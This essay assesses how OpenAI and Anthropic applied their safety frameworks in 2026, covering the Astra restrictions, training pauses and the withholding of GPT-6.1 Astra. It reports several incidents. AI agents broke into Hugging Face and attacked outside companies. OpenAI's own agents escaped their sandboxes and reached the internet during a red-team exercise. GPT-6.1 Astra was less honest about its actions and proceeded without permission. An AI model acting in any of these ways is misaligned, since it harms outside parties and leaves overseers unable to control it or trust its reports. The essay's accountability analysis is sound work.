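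The Astra decision looks most like a working procedure. OpenAI had published its framework in December 2023, long before any model came close to the Critical level. According to OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), the company concluded on the evening of 6 August that it could not rule out that level, and announced the restrictions the next day. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that the framework required the slowdown. OpenAI applied the framework while the result was still uncertain, though it could have waited for confirmation. It later gave only a small group of testers access to Astra's full hacking ability, although it regards selling AI for cyber defence as a critical source of revenue, according to Fortune (2026).

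The same framework let OpenAI decide when its own safeguards were sufficient. On 1 September, OpenAI confirmed that Astra was at the Critical level and, in the same post, declared the model's safeguards sufficient for release. Altman described an even less specific standard when he explained the wider training pause. He wrote that OpenAI had always said it would act "if we felt" that capabilities were outpacing safety, according to ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Slows Down AI Training After Cybersecurity Concerns Over New Model* (2026). Such a judgment may be right, but outsiders can't check whether OpenAI should have reached it sooner.

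The training pauses were mostly reactive. OpenAI extended its monitoring to all tool-using training and tests of its strongest models only after the Hugging Face incident exposed the gap. It restarted its largest run on 28 August, saying new safety and security requirements were in place. About three weeks later, a configuration error gave a research model limited internet access. The August pause had therefore not made OpenAI's research systems secure, and the company had no reliable test for when to resume.

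OpenAI made better use of the September halt. Teams of its own AI agents tried to break out of their sandboxes, and they found unknown software flaws and misconfigured services that let them escape, move between systems and reach the internet. OpenAI fixed these problems before it resumed training, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. It would not have needed to search so hard or publish the results if the pause had been only for show. OpenAI now trains its frontier models without live internet access.

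GPT-6.1 Astra is a different case, because researchers raised the concerns during internal testing and no outsider had been harmed. thezvi's *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned* reports that Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, told The Wall Street Journal that the model was less honest than its predecessor about what it had done, and that it pushed ahead with tasks without asking permission. The decision not to release it looks like progress from April 2025, when OpenAI released the sycophantic GPT-4o update despite its testers' unease, although Astra had failed measured tests, which are easier to act on than a tester's impression. Altman called the decision part of the normal course of business, since the model would not have been good for users. OpenAI also gave up fairly little by skipping the release, because the previous model was less than a month old. It would be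 harder to hold back a dangerous model that customers liked, as they had liked the GPT-4o update.

Less is publicly known about how Anthropic made its decisions. Its summer pause resembles OpenAI's first pause because it followed attacks by Anthropic's agents on outside companies. The six-week delay in November had no such trigger, according to the company, and no rule required it. Amodei gave no figure for what the delay cost.

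A company would show convincingly that a procedure works if it followed a rule it had written earlier, gave up something valuable by doing so, and was not under public pressure from a recent incident. The Astra restrictions meet the first two conditions, but they came less than three weeks after OpenAI learned that its agents had broken into Hugging Face. Anthropic gave up something valuable when it delayed in November without an immediate trigger, but the delay depended on its leaders' judgement, and different leaders could have carried on.
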